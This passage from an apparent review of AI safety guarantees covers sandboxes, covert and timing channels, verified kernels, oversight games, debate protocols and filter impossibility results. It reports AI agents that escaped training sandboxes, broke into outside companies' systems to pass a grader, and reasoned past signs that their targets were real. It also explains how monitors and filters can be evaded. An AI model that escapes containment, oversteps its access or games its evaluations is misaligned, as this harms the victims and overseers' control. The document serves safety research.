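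Secrets arrive in a sealed container. The agent's program can apply a function to the contents only if that function uses no access rights, which means it cannot write to a file or contact a server. The result stays sealed, so if the program prints it, the agent sees only asterisks, while the user sees the text through a separate channel. For tasks such as summarising a secret report, the program can pass the sealed text to a second language model that the owner trusts and runs locally.

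Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained passwords and other secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attacks that planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

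| Model | Trials | Sealed secrets | Unsealed secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with planted instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with planted instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

Over all 131 trials, Claude scored 98.5% and MiniMax 91.6% with unsealed secrets. With sealed secrets, Claude completed 99.2% of the tasks and MiniMax 90.0%. On two customer-service benchmarks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing typed programs than when calling tools in the usual way. On a software repair benchmark, MiniMax dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

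By themselves, 131 trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of about 2%. The stronger evidence is that the compiler checks every program the agent submits. Like a proof checker's soundness, the guarantee applies whoever or whatever wrote the program, but it depends on the trusted base working correctly. That base includes the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the programs and the local model. The feature that tracks access rights is still experimental, and a stronger AI may be better at finding programs that the compiler wrongly accepts.

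The type system does not cover timing or external programs that the agent starts. For example, a function could take longer when one bit of a 128-bit key is 1 than when it is 0, so an agent that can measure the time learns that bit. It could learn the whole key by repeating this for all 128 bits. In a separate test on a standard set of attacks, TACIT blocked every planted instruction except one.

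A wrapper of this kind could have let the gym agent cancel only its own user's bookings, without anyone having to define harm to other customers. Someone would still have had to think of tying the right to cancel a booking to its owner.

### Certificates that the model cannot forge

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) uses another narrow wrapper. A language model proposes a design, and ordinary code calculates whether the design obeys the relevant physical equations. The wrapper covers five fields, including drone rotors, DNA strands and electrical filters. A run can end with the verdict "certified", "impossible" or "unknown".

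The engine can calculate correctly and still certify the wrong thing. One of the test goals gives two orbiting bodies of 36 and 29 solar masses and asks the model to verify that their chirp mass is 50. The chirp mass, which affects the gravitational waves from such a pair, is

$$M_c = \sqrt[5]{\frac{m_1^3\, m_2^3}{m_1+m_2}}$$

The correct value is 28.1, so the system should refuse. But if the model can choose which masses to send to the engine, it can submit two bodies of about 57.4 solar masses each. Their chirp mass is 50, so the engine certifies that value, although the question was about different bodies.

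Vyas and Stoev prevent this by having the engine read the fixed masses from the goal. The model may choose only what the goal leaves open, and the engine calculates the certified quantity itself. On three astrophysics goals, with five attempts at each, the model got false certificates from the forgeable engine in 10 of the 15 attempts. The stricter engine issued no false certificates in 80 trials across all the fields. Those trials used two models and included a deliberate software fault.

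The loop also made the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more useful. It reached a certified design for 44 of 50 feasible goals, compared with 26 valid designs out of 50 without the engine. Llama 3.3 70B reached 33. In many of its failures, its output included the right value after the engine's correction, but it never resubmitted the design.

Vyas and Stoev also tried a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 25 impossible goals. It got no false certificates, but it never reached any verdict. They ran it only with the forgeable engine, so this trial does not test the stricter one.

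With the forgeable engine, the number of false certificates on those 25 goals was 0 for the weak model, 1 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2 for Gemini. The differences are too small to establish a trend, but they fit the expectation that a flawed checker becomes less safe as the model improves. None of the three models is close to the strongest of 2026, so the case for the stricter engine depends more on its design than on the trials.

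The guarantee covers only the verdict "certified". The system declares a goal impossible after several different attempts fail for the same reason. This does not prove that the goal is impossible, and the system wrongly rejected one feasible goal. Certification also guarantees only that a design satisfies the engine's equations. A certified drug particle could still fail in the laboratory because of forces the equations omit.

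### When two safe agents are unsafe together

A guarantee for each agent does not give a guarantee for all of them together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves this with an example of only three capabilities, by which it means things a system can do. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that a system with both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f:

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$$

Let cl(A) be everything a system can reach from a set of capabilities A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

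$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

An agent with only u₁ passes a safety check, and so does an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can reach f. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences could fail in the same way if someone joined two permitted sequences into a dangerous one.

The problem arises only when a rule needs at least two inputs. If every rule needed just one, two agents together could reach nothing that one of them couldn't reach alone. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but it adds some evidence about how common they are. Of 900 recorded tool-use sessions from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Few of those steps may be dangerous, but checking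 each tool separately would miss any that are.

A wrapper can instead check all the agents as one system. Computing cl(A) takes only time proportional to the total size of the rules. TACIT's types could also help, because an agent can pass on only rights it holds, and the compiler rejects a sub-agent's program if it uses any others. Odersky and colleagues left a full test with several agents to future work.

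Such a check can use only rules that someone has written down. A pair of more capable agents may find a way to reach f that is not in those rules, and the check would still classify the pair as safe.

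## Does a sandbox hold as the system inside gets stronger?

The wrappers in the previous section check what an AI proposes to do. A sandbox instead restricts what a program can read, change and reach, whatever the program tries. Nobody has to predict the program's plans or list every harmful combination of actions, so a sandbox could in principle contain a system of any capability. However, the system's work must leave the sandbox to be useful, and the system might misuse any opening.

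### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, could secretly send the customer's income to its author. A miscalculation would leave wrong figures as evidence, but a leak would usually leave no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem and wanted a solution that would work for an arbitrary program, so the class Π from the first section had to contain every program anyone could write.

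A program can leak data through storage, for example by saving a file that its author opens later. It can also use a legitimate channel, such as the bill that the author has to receive. A bill that could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 256 carries 8 bits, enough for one letter of the customer's name. The program can also use a covert channel, which nobody designed for communication. If it makes the computer work hard for one second and rest for the next, another program on the same machine can notice the pattern. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

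Total isolation would stop all of this, but the confined program could then call no other program, not even the operating system, and Lampson considered that impractical. He relied instead on a trusted operating system to block each channel, but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the program down so that it uses the machine in a fixed pattern. This can be inefficient, so a customer may settle for a limit on how many bits leak.

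### Why useful output is a way out

Lampson's rules let the program return its results to the customer freely. With an AI, this is dangerous in itself, because people who read the results may run the AI's code, follow its advice or give it more access. A sandbox that blocked all results would make the AI useless.

Developers can limit how much information the AI can send out of the sandbox. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while a page of 500 words, each chosen from a list of 1,024, can carry 5,000. A one-bit limit rules out some harms, since a computer virus can't fit into one bit, but it doesn't limit the consequences of the answer. If engineers ask whether a damaged dam will hold and the AI falsely answers yes, thousands of people may die.

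Ammann proposes that an AI should prove its answer is the only correct one. This works much like masking, but most requests, such as those for a plan or an essay, have no single correct answer. Some designers try to give a boxed system no motive to influence its readers, but a sandbox by itself has to work even if the system has such a motive.

### What each layer trusts

Suppose an AI writes and tests software inside a sandbox on a server. The processor keeps each program to its own part of the memory, which works only if the chip has no exploitable flaw. The operating system controls which files and devices the AI may use, and this control depends on the processor and the operating system's own code. Network rules limit which other computers the AI can contact, and they depend on the equipment that applies them and on every service they allow the AI to reach. The people who read the AI's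 output rely on their own judgement.

These layers mostly block different ways out. The operating system can't stop a message that the network rules allow, and the network rules can't stop an argument that persuades a reader. Suppose the chance of an exploitable weakness is 0.1% in the processor, 1% in the operating system, 5% in a permitted network service and 10% in the reader's judgement. The chance that at least one way out exists could then be as high as 16.1%. Making the processor and operating system perfect would lower that maximum only to 15%. The layers do overlap somewhat, since a network filter on a separate machine may still work after the operating system fails.

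### The best case: a kernel with a proof

The strongest guarantees for any of these layers come from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a small operating system core that has full control of the hardware and leaves everything else, such as file storage and networking, to ordinary programs. One of the main proofs about seL4 covers 8,830 lines of C code, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines.

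One proof shows that the kernel's C code does what a formal specification describes, for every possible sequence of requests. This rules out programming errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Other proofs show that the specification enforces the access rules, so a program cannot read or change memory it has no rights to. For some processors, an automatic tool also confirms that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The theorems cover every program that runs on the kernel, including any written by a superintelligence, so they meet the first condition for capability-independence.

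seL4's developers advise anyone who doubts the result to worry about the assumptions rather than the proof, which a small separate program can check. The proofs assume that the hardware works as its formal model describes and that the code that starts the machine is correct. seL4's summary of its proofs notes that some properties are available only on certain processors and in certain configurations. The developer must also set the access rights correctly. If the developer lets the AI use a program that controls the network, the kernel will correctly allow it to, and every theorem will still be true.

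### Why timing lies outside the proof

A functional proof is about results. It treats the kernel as a rule F that turns the current state and a request into a new state and a reply:

$$F(\text{state}, \text{request}) = (\text{new state}, \text{reply})$$

Time does not appear in this formula. A value in the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, may arrive in about a nanosecond, while one from main memory may take a hundred. The value is the same, so the specification treats the two cases as identical. *Time Protection* (2018) describes such hardware features as "functionally transparent to software" and explains that programs compete for space in them, which creates timing channels.

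*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison 2026, slides) describes a simple case in which two programs share a cache and the kernel prevents either from reading the other's memory. When one program uses some of its memory, it changes the contents of the cache. This slows some of the other program's reads, which lets that program infer what the first one did. If the first program sends one bit this way each time the processor switches between them, and there are 1,000 switches a second, it can send a one-megabyte file in a little over two hours.

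The confidentiality proof holds only for channels in the hardware model. It assumes that the model includes every channel, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says, "We know this not to be the case." In practice, the proof covers all the storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels.

Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and others have developed a defence called time protection. When the processor switches programs, the operating system clears the previous program's traces from the shared hardware and makes every switch take the same time. But Ge found that the Intel-type and Arm processors she tested had no way to clear some of these traces, so software alone could not close every channel. Researchers are now adding time protection to seL4's proofs, but the result will still depend on suitable hardware.

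This gap is real but limited for an AI in a sandbox. A timing channel can leak a password, but it does not let a program write to forbidden memory, and it works only if something outside the sandbox receives the message. A developer can give the AI its own computer, so that no other program shares its cache, and release its answers only at fixed times. Neither precaution becomes less effective as the AI gets stronger.

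### What the undecidability theorem rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) argued that strict containment is impossible even in theory. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

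Now suppose there were a procedure called Harm that always finishes and correctly reports whether a program would ever harm people. Take any program T and build a new program B in two steps:

1. B simulates T, which harms nobody.
2. If the simulation stops, B does something harmful.

B causes harm exactly when T stops, so checking B with Harm would tell us whether T stops. This would work for every T, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether every program stops. Harm therefore cannot exist.

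The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but a procedure can still be right about a particular program. For example, a program that prints the number 4 and stops will clearly not take over a power station.

A checker can still refuse every program it cannot prove safe, as in proof-carrying code, but it must then reject some harmless programs. In the example, it would reject B whenever nobody can prove that T runs forever, even if T does.

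Most sandboxes limit what a program can do, so they don't depend on predicting what it will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whether or not the program tries. The theorem matters more when people have to decide whether to use something that came out of the sandbox, such as a program the AI wrote.

The argument also has little to do with superintelligence, because B needs no intelligence and the result was just as true of the computers of the 1950s. Besides, real computers have limited memory. A program with one kilobyte of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2⁸¹⁹² states, so it must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps. The question is therefore decidable for any real machine, but answering it by running the program would take far longer than the age of the universe.

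### The July 2026 escapes

In May 2026, OpenAI began training several research models in cloud sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). For many tasks, the models had no internet access and were not allowed to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents still began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, when OpenAI listed the rebuild as complete, agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again.

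The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to one of the tests. They carried out more than 17,600 actions there between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). They obtained some private data, and by 19 July they also had full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. That day, an alert led OpenAI to investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had broken into four accounts on four public services, and that another company, Modal Labs, said an agent had accessed its systems.

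An unreleased model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, although some GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part. The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. Most of the agents already had the required answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. So a system may search for a way out of its sandbox simply because it is stuck on a task, without any wish to be free. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

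The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. Claude used only basic techniques. In one case it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it about an hour later.

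The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but then reasoned that they were not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models are more careful.

Martin reported that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems that summer. AISI, which tests other organisations' models, also published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour in a routine test. In October it described security changes to its test environment and the work that remained.

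### Misconfiguration or ability?

Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The path to the internet was open, and trying to connect from inside the sandbox before each test would probably have revealed it.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by using flaws that nobody had known about. But those flaws were in a service that OpenAI had deliberately provided so that models could install software. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems, tells TIME that the connection to this service meant the sandbox was never truly sealed. An OpenAI employee says in the same article that models had escaped before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Both are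 probably right, because OpenAI left an opening and it took a capable system to get through it.

The difference between a misconfiguration and a software flaw matters less when the system inside the sandbox is looking for faults. Suppose a sandbox depends on 10,000 settings and pieces of code, each with a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that opens a way out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 63%. An ordinary program that uses ten of them has only about a 0.1% chance of hitting such a mistake, so the sandbox may run for years without trouble. A system that can check all 10,000 and recognise a mistake will find a way out whenever there is one.

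A more capable system can recognise and use more of the mistakes in a sandbox. A weak system may get through only an obvious gap, like the one in Anthropic's tests, while a stronger one can also use flaws that no human expert has noticed. Agents that share what they learn can find more flaws than any of them could alone, which is another case of systems that are safe separately but not together.

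The distinction still matters for repairs, because developers can find an open connection and keep it closed, but they cannot check for a flaw that nobody has discovered. OpenAI's rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet only briefly. A verified kernel would not have helped either, because the agents were allowed to contact the faulty service.

Removing the connection would have helped. Khlaaf has audited systems of the kind found in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. A disconnected computer can't be attacked through a download service or used to attack one, however capable the AI on it is. But somebody then has to carry software in and results out, and the AI may influence that person.

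### How the hardened network fell

AISI's tests on its simulated company network, Zero Energy, give more controlled evidence of what strong models can do to a well-defended system. The tests measure whether a model can break into a network rather than escape a sandbox, but the results are still relevant because many sandboxes rely on similar software and network rules.

AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The network had separate areas for offices, system administrators and research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for it. They were told only to gain administrator control of the research area.

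| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be far too high for anyone relying on such a network to confine an AI.

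Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

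The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI watched for attacks or responded to them, and a real security team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models skip an early stage of the attack.

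The router error makes the result weaker evidence of what the models can do against a network without such a mistake. It is also a warning to anyone building a sandbox, because this network still contained an unintended opening after specialists had spent months securing it, with a government agency reviewing the design.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet agents running the same model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model that cannot defeat a hardened test network may still get through the weaker barriers around it in everyday use. The Astra models are stronger, and OpenAI says they were not involved in the July attack.

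Some barriers still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any rated Elite. These results are good evidence about GPT-6 Astra, but not about its successors.

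## Can a weaker monitor watch a stronger system?

A sandbox has to let useful work out, and somebody has to inspect that work before people act on it. Strong AI systems produce more than people can read, so the inspector will often be another AI, probably a weaker one that the developers trust more. This monitor may read the system's answers, its actions or its written reasoning. Unlike the shield on the water tank, it rarely has an exact rule to apply, so it has to use judgement.

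How well a monitor judges a system depends on the gap between their capabilities, which is why Garrabrant worried about relative scale. An accounting student can probably spot another student's false invoice but not a veteran fraudster's, while a veteran auditor might spot both.

The capability gap between monitor and system doesn't matter when checking stays easy however hard the work becomes, as with formal proofs. Business plans and research advice don't come with proofs, so researchers have measured how quickly monitoring gets worse as the gap grows and have looked for tasks where it doesn't get worse.

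### Ratings for the Guard and the Houdini

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They had language models play both roles against each other and gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, then

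$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An equally rated Guard wins half the time, one 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

Each model also had a general rating, for which Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is good enough to play at all, then to rise in a straight line with general ability, and finally to level off once the model plays perfectly. On the rising part, with general ratings $g_G$ and $g_H$,

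$$E_G = a_G + m_G\,g_G, \qquad E_H = a_H + m_H\,g_H$$

If both slopes equal $m$, the difference $E_H - E_G$ is $(a_H - a_G) + m(g_H - g_G)$, so the two systems' capabilities affect the Guard's chances only through the gap $g_H - g_G$. If the Houdini's slope is zero, a more capable Houdini is no harder to stop.

The levelling-off also matters because a monitoring task in which the Guard had a strategy that always wins would give a guarantee that holds at any capability. Engels and colleagues tested their model on a game with such a strategy, Counting-to-21, by having language models write programs to play it. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always reach 6, 11, 16 and then 21, whatever the opponent does, so even a superintelligence would lose to a child who knew this.

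None of the four oversight games in the study has a known strategy of this kind. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two debaters and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden flaw that the Houdini has added. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates what happens.

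| Game | How ratings changed with general ability | Success of stepwise oversight at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both rose, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard's rose, the Houdini's stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both rose, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard's rose, the Houdini's stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column comes from a calculation in which each overseen system then oversees a stronger one. The rates fall further when the gap is wider. A slope in the Guard's favour is evidently not enough if the Guard starts too far behind. The figure for Debate is not very reassuring either, since a judge guessing at random would get about half of single debates right.

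The results for code are better than the slopes suggest. Stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because they produced more working flaws. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it. But these flaws were simple and often obvious to people, whereas an attack on real software can be spread over many files.

A game about escaping also differs from a real escape, and the models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than those of 2026. The linear trends may not continue. Still, the study is useful for assessing any proposed monitor, because developers can measure the two slopes before the gap becomes large.

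### Climbing the gap in steps

Developers could use a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model to oversee the next, until they reach a very strong model. Each gap in capability is smaller than if the weak model oversaw the very strong one directly, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose both slopes are 1, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and the final system is 400 points above the first Guard. With one step, the capability gap cancels the advantage, so the Guard wins 50% of the time. With two steps, the Guard has a 200-point advantage in each, so it wins each about 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With ten steps, it wins each 89% of the time but all ten only 31% of the time.

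Without the 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Adding steps helps only when the Guard already has an advantage at the task. The calculation also assumes that the next model is fully trustworthy if the Guard wins its game, but a model that passed inspection by luck would pursue its own goals when inspecting its successor.

### A debate before a weaker judge

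Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an attempt to build a task that favours the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who has won. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge much weaker than both debaters can still reach the right answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls library code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

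The same idea works for a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in 7, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice has to state the result at the halfway point. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 20 rounds a single step is left, which the judge checks. If Alice's answer is wrong and Bob picks correctly every time, that step contains an error and Bob wins.

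Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use debates like this to settle problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone. Making Alice cleverer does not help her if she is wrong, because the judge only has to check one small claim. But the researchers assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the half that contains the error.

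### Flaws that neither side can find

A real Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments on debate.

Prime numbers give an example. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a product of two large random primes. Suppose Alice claims that such a product, x, is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of x. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If only one range contains a factor, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing it. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that Bob's range contains a factor is one in a million.

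Alice only needs to divide an easy question into hard ones, and she doesn't need to know the factor either. An honest debater can therefore lose to a liar of the same ability.

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power if debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. But this gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that the judge had to examine only a small part of a very long argument.

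### Asking for probabilities instead

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false claims is, which is easier than finding the false one. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

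In each round, Alice earns a reward if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses the same amount if she was wrong. The amount grows with the size of the error. Before the last round, the protocol checks Bob's probability for a claim against the probabilities he gives to its parts. In the last round, it checks his probability against human judgement. Alice also receives a starting reward that depends on how likely Bob thought her original answer was.

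Suppose Alice makes 100 claims that must all be true for her answer to be right, and both debaters can tell that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still give Alice's answer no chance. When Alice picks a claim, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she divides that claim in the same way, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw from Bob if she cannot find it herself.

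The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds after the start and ρ a measure, explained below, of how sensitive the argument is to errors. If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a suitable argument, then against any Bob

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

For every strategy that Alice might use, there is also a Bob who keeps her average payoff to

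$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}] \le \frac{P(\text{Alice is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η can be as small as Bob's computing power allows. If Alice is correct on only 60% of questions, this Bob holds her to 60% of the honest payoff plus η. Training that rewards Alice for winning should therefore push her towards correct answers.

### What the new protocol assumes

The added assumption is stability, which means small doubts about the parts of an argument cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion's truth value changes with probability at most ρε.

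Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong has ρ = 100, the maximum for 100 parts. Long mathematical proofs are like this, so this kind of debate suits cumulative evidence better than reasoning in which every step must be correct.

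An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, but Bob can defend against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting correct answers rather than accepting false ones.

However, the guarantee can require a lot of effort from Bob. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds after the start, the honest payoff is only about one in 4 million. Telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one requires an η smaller than that. The theorem's limit on Bob's effort grows with 1/η², which is then more than 10¹³. The limit also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

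Under the theorem, the capability gap that matters is the one between the two debaters. The judge may be much weaker than both, as long as Bob can use somewhat more computing power than Alice and train against her strategy. This is an improvement because a developer can train two similar systems more easily than it can make people smarter.

But the judge must still answer the last question correctly, and the proof assumes that human judgement is reliable and that a clever debater cannot influence it. This is plausible when the question is about a library's version number, but much less so when it is about whether a paragraph is misleading. A more capable debater may also be better at steering the argument towards questions that people get wrong. The theorem further assumes that training produces the strategies it describes. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate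 to deceive the judge, which Bob would not do if he were trying to win.

The first published version of the theorem defined stability in a way that left an error in the proof. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

### What a fast filter cannot catch

Filters are monitors that read each prompt before it reaches a model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and block the harmful ones. A filter has to run much faster than the model to be worth using on every request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can catch every harmful prompt.

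The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. To solve one, you start with a number and square it again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, you have to do the squarings one after another, so more computers don't help. But n is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut.

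For example, if n = 77, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the repeated squaring. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the answer from 2⁴ = 16. In practice, n has hundreds of digits and the number of squarings is very large.

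Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request in a puzzle that a specially built model has time to solve but a much faster filter doesn't. They prove that without the solution, the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones. If the model and the user share a secret key, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail.

The result for answers holds even when the filter is not weaker than the model. For any model, there is another that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. In the proof, working out the harm takes more time than either the model or the filter has. The harmful answers are like a business plan whose effects nobody can calculate in advance.

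The theorems prove that bad cases exist, not that filters fail on the models people use. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Ordinary models do not routinely solve hidden puzzles, so a filter may catch nearly everything in practice. But no outside filter of the kind Ball and colleagues study can be guaranteed to work on every possible model.

Several kinds of check remain possible. The theorem about prompts does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, provided the model and the user have no keys. Nor do the results rule out checks that use the model's internal calculations, although researchers would first have to learn to interpret them. The proof also needs a large variety of harmless prompts among which an attacker can hide a message, so it does not apply to a booking assistant that accepts only 20 fixed commands.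 Finally, the theorem covers only filters that let most harmless prompts through, so it does not rule out one that rejects anything it cannot prove safe.

The cryptographic assumption here supports an impossibility proof rather than a safety guarantee, as it would in a proof system. If somebody finds a fast way to solve time-lock puzzles, the impossibility proof fails, but that does not make any filter reliable. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 version, and cryptographers have since built versions from lattice problems that may resist such computers.

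Ball and colleagues direct part of their argument at Bengio's Scientist AI. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if its guardrail has to be as intelligent as it is. One answer is that a system that only predicts consequences may be easier to trust than an equally capable one that acts. This is a claim about the guardrail's goals and training, and the theorems do not settle it.

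### Why hard tasks should leave written evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may catch a plan that the answer or action would not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this could work even on a system stronger than the monitor.

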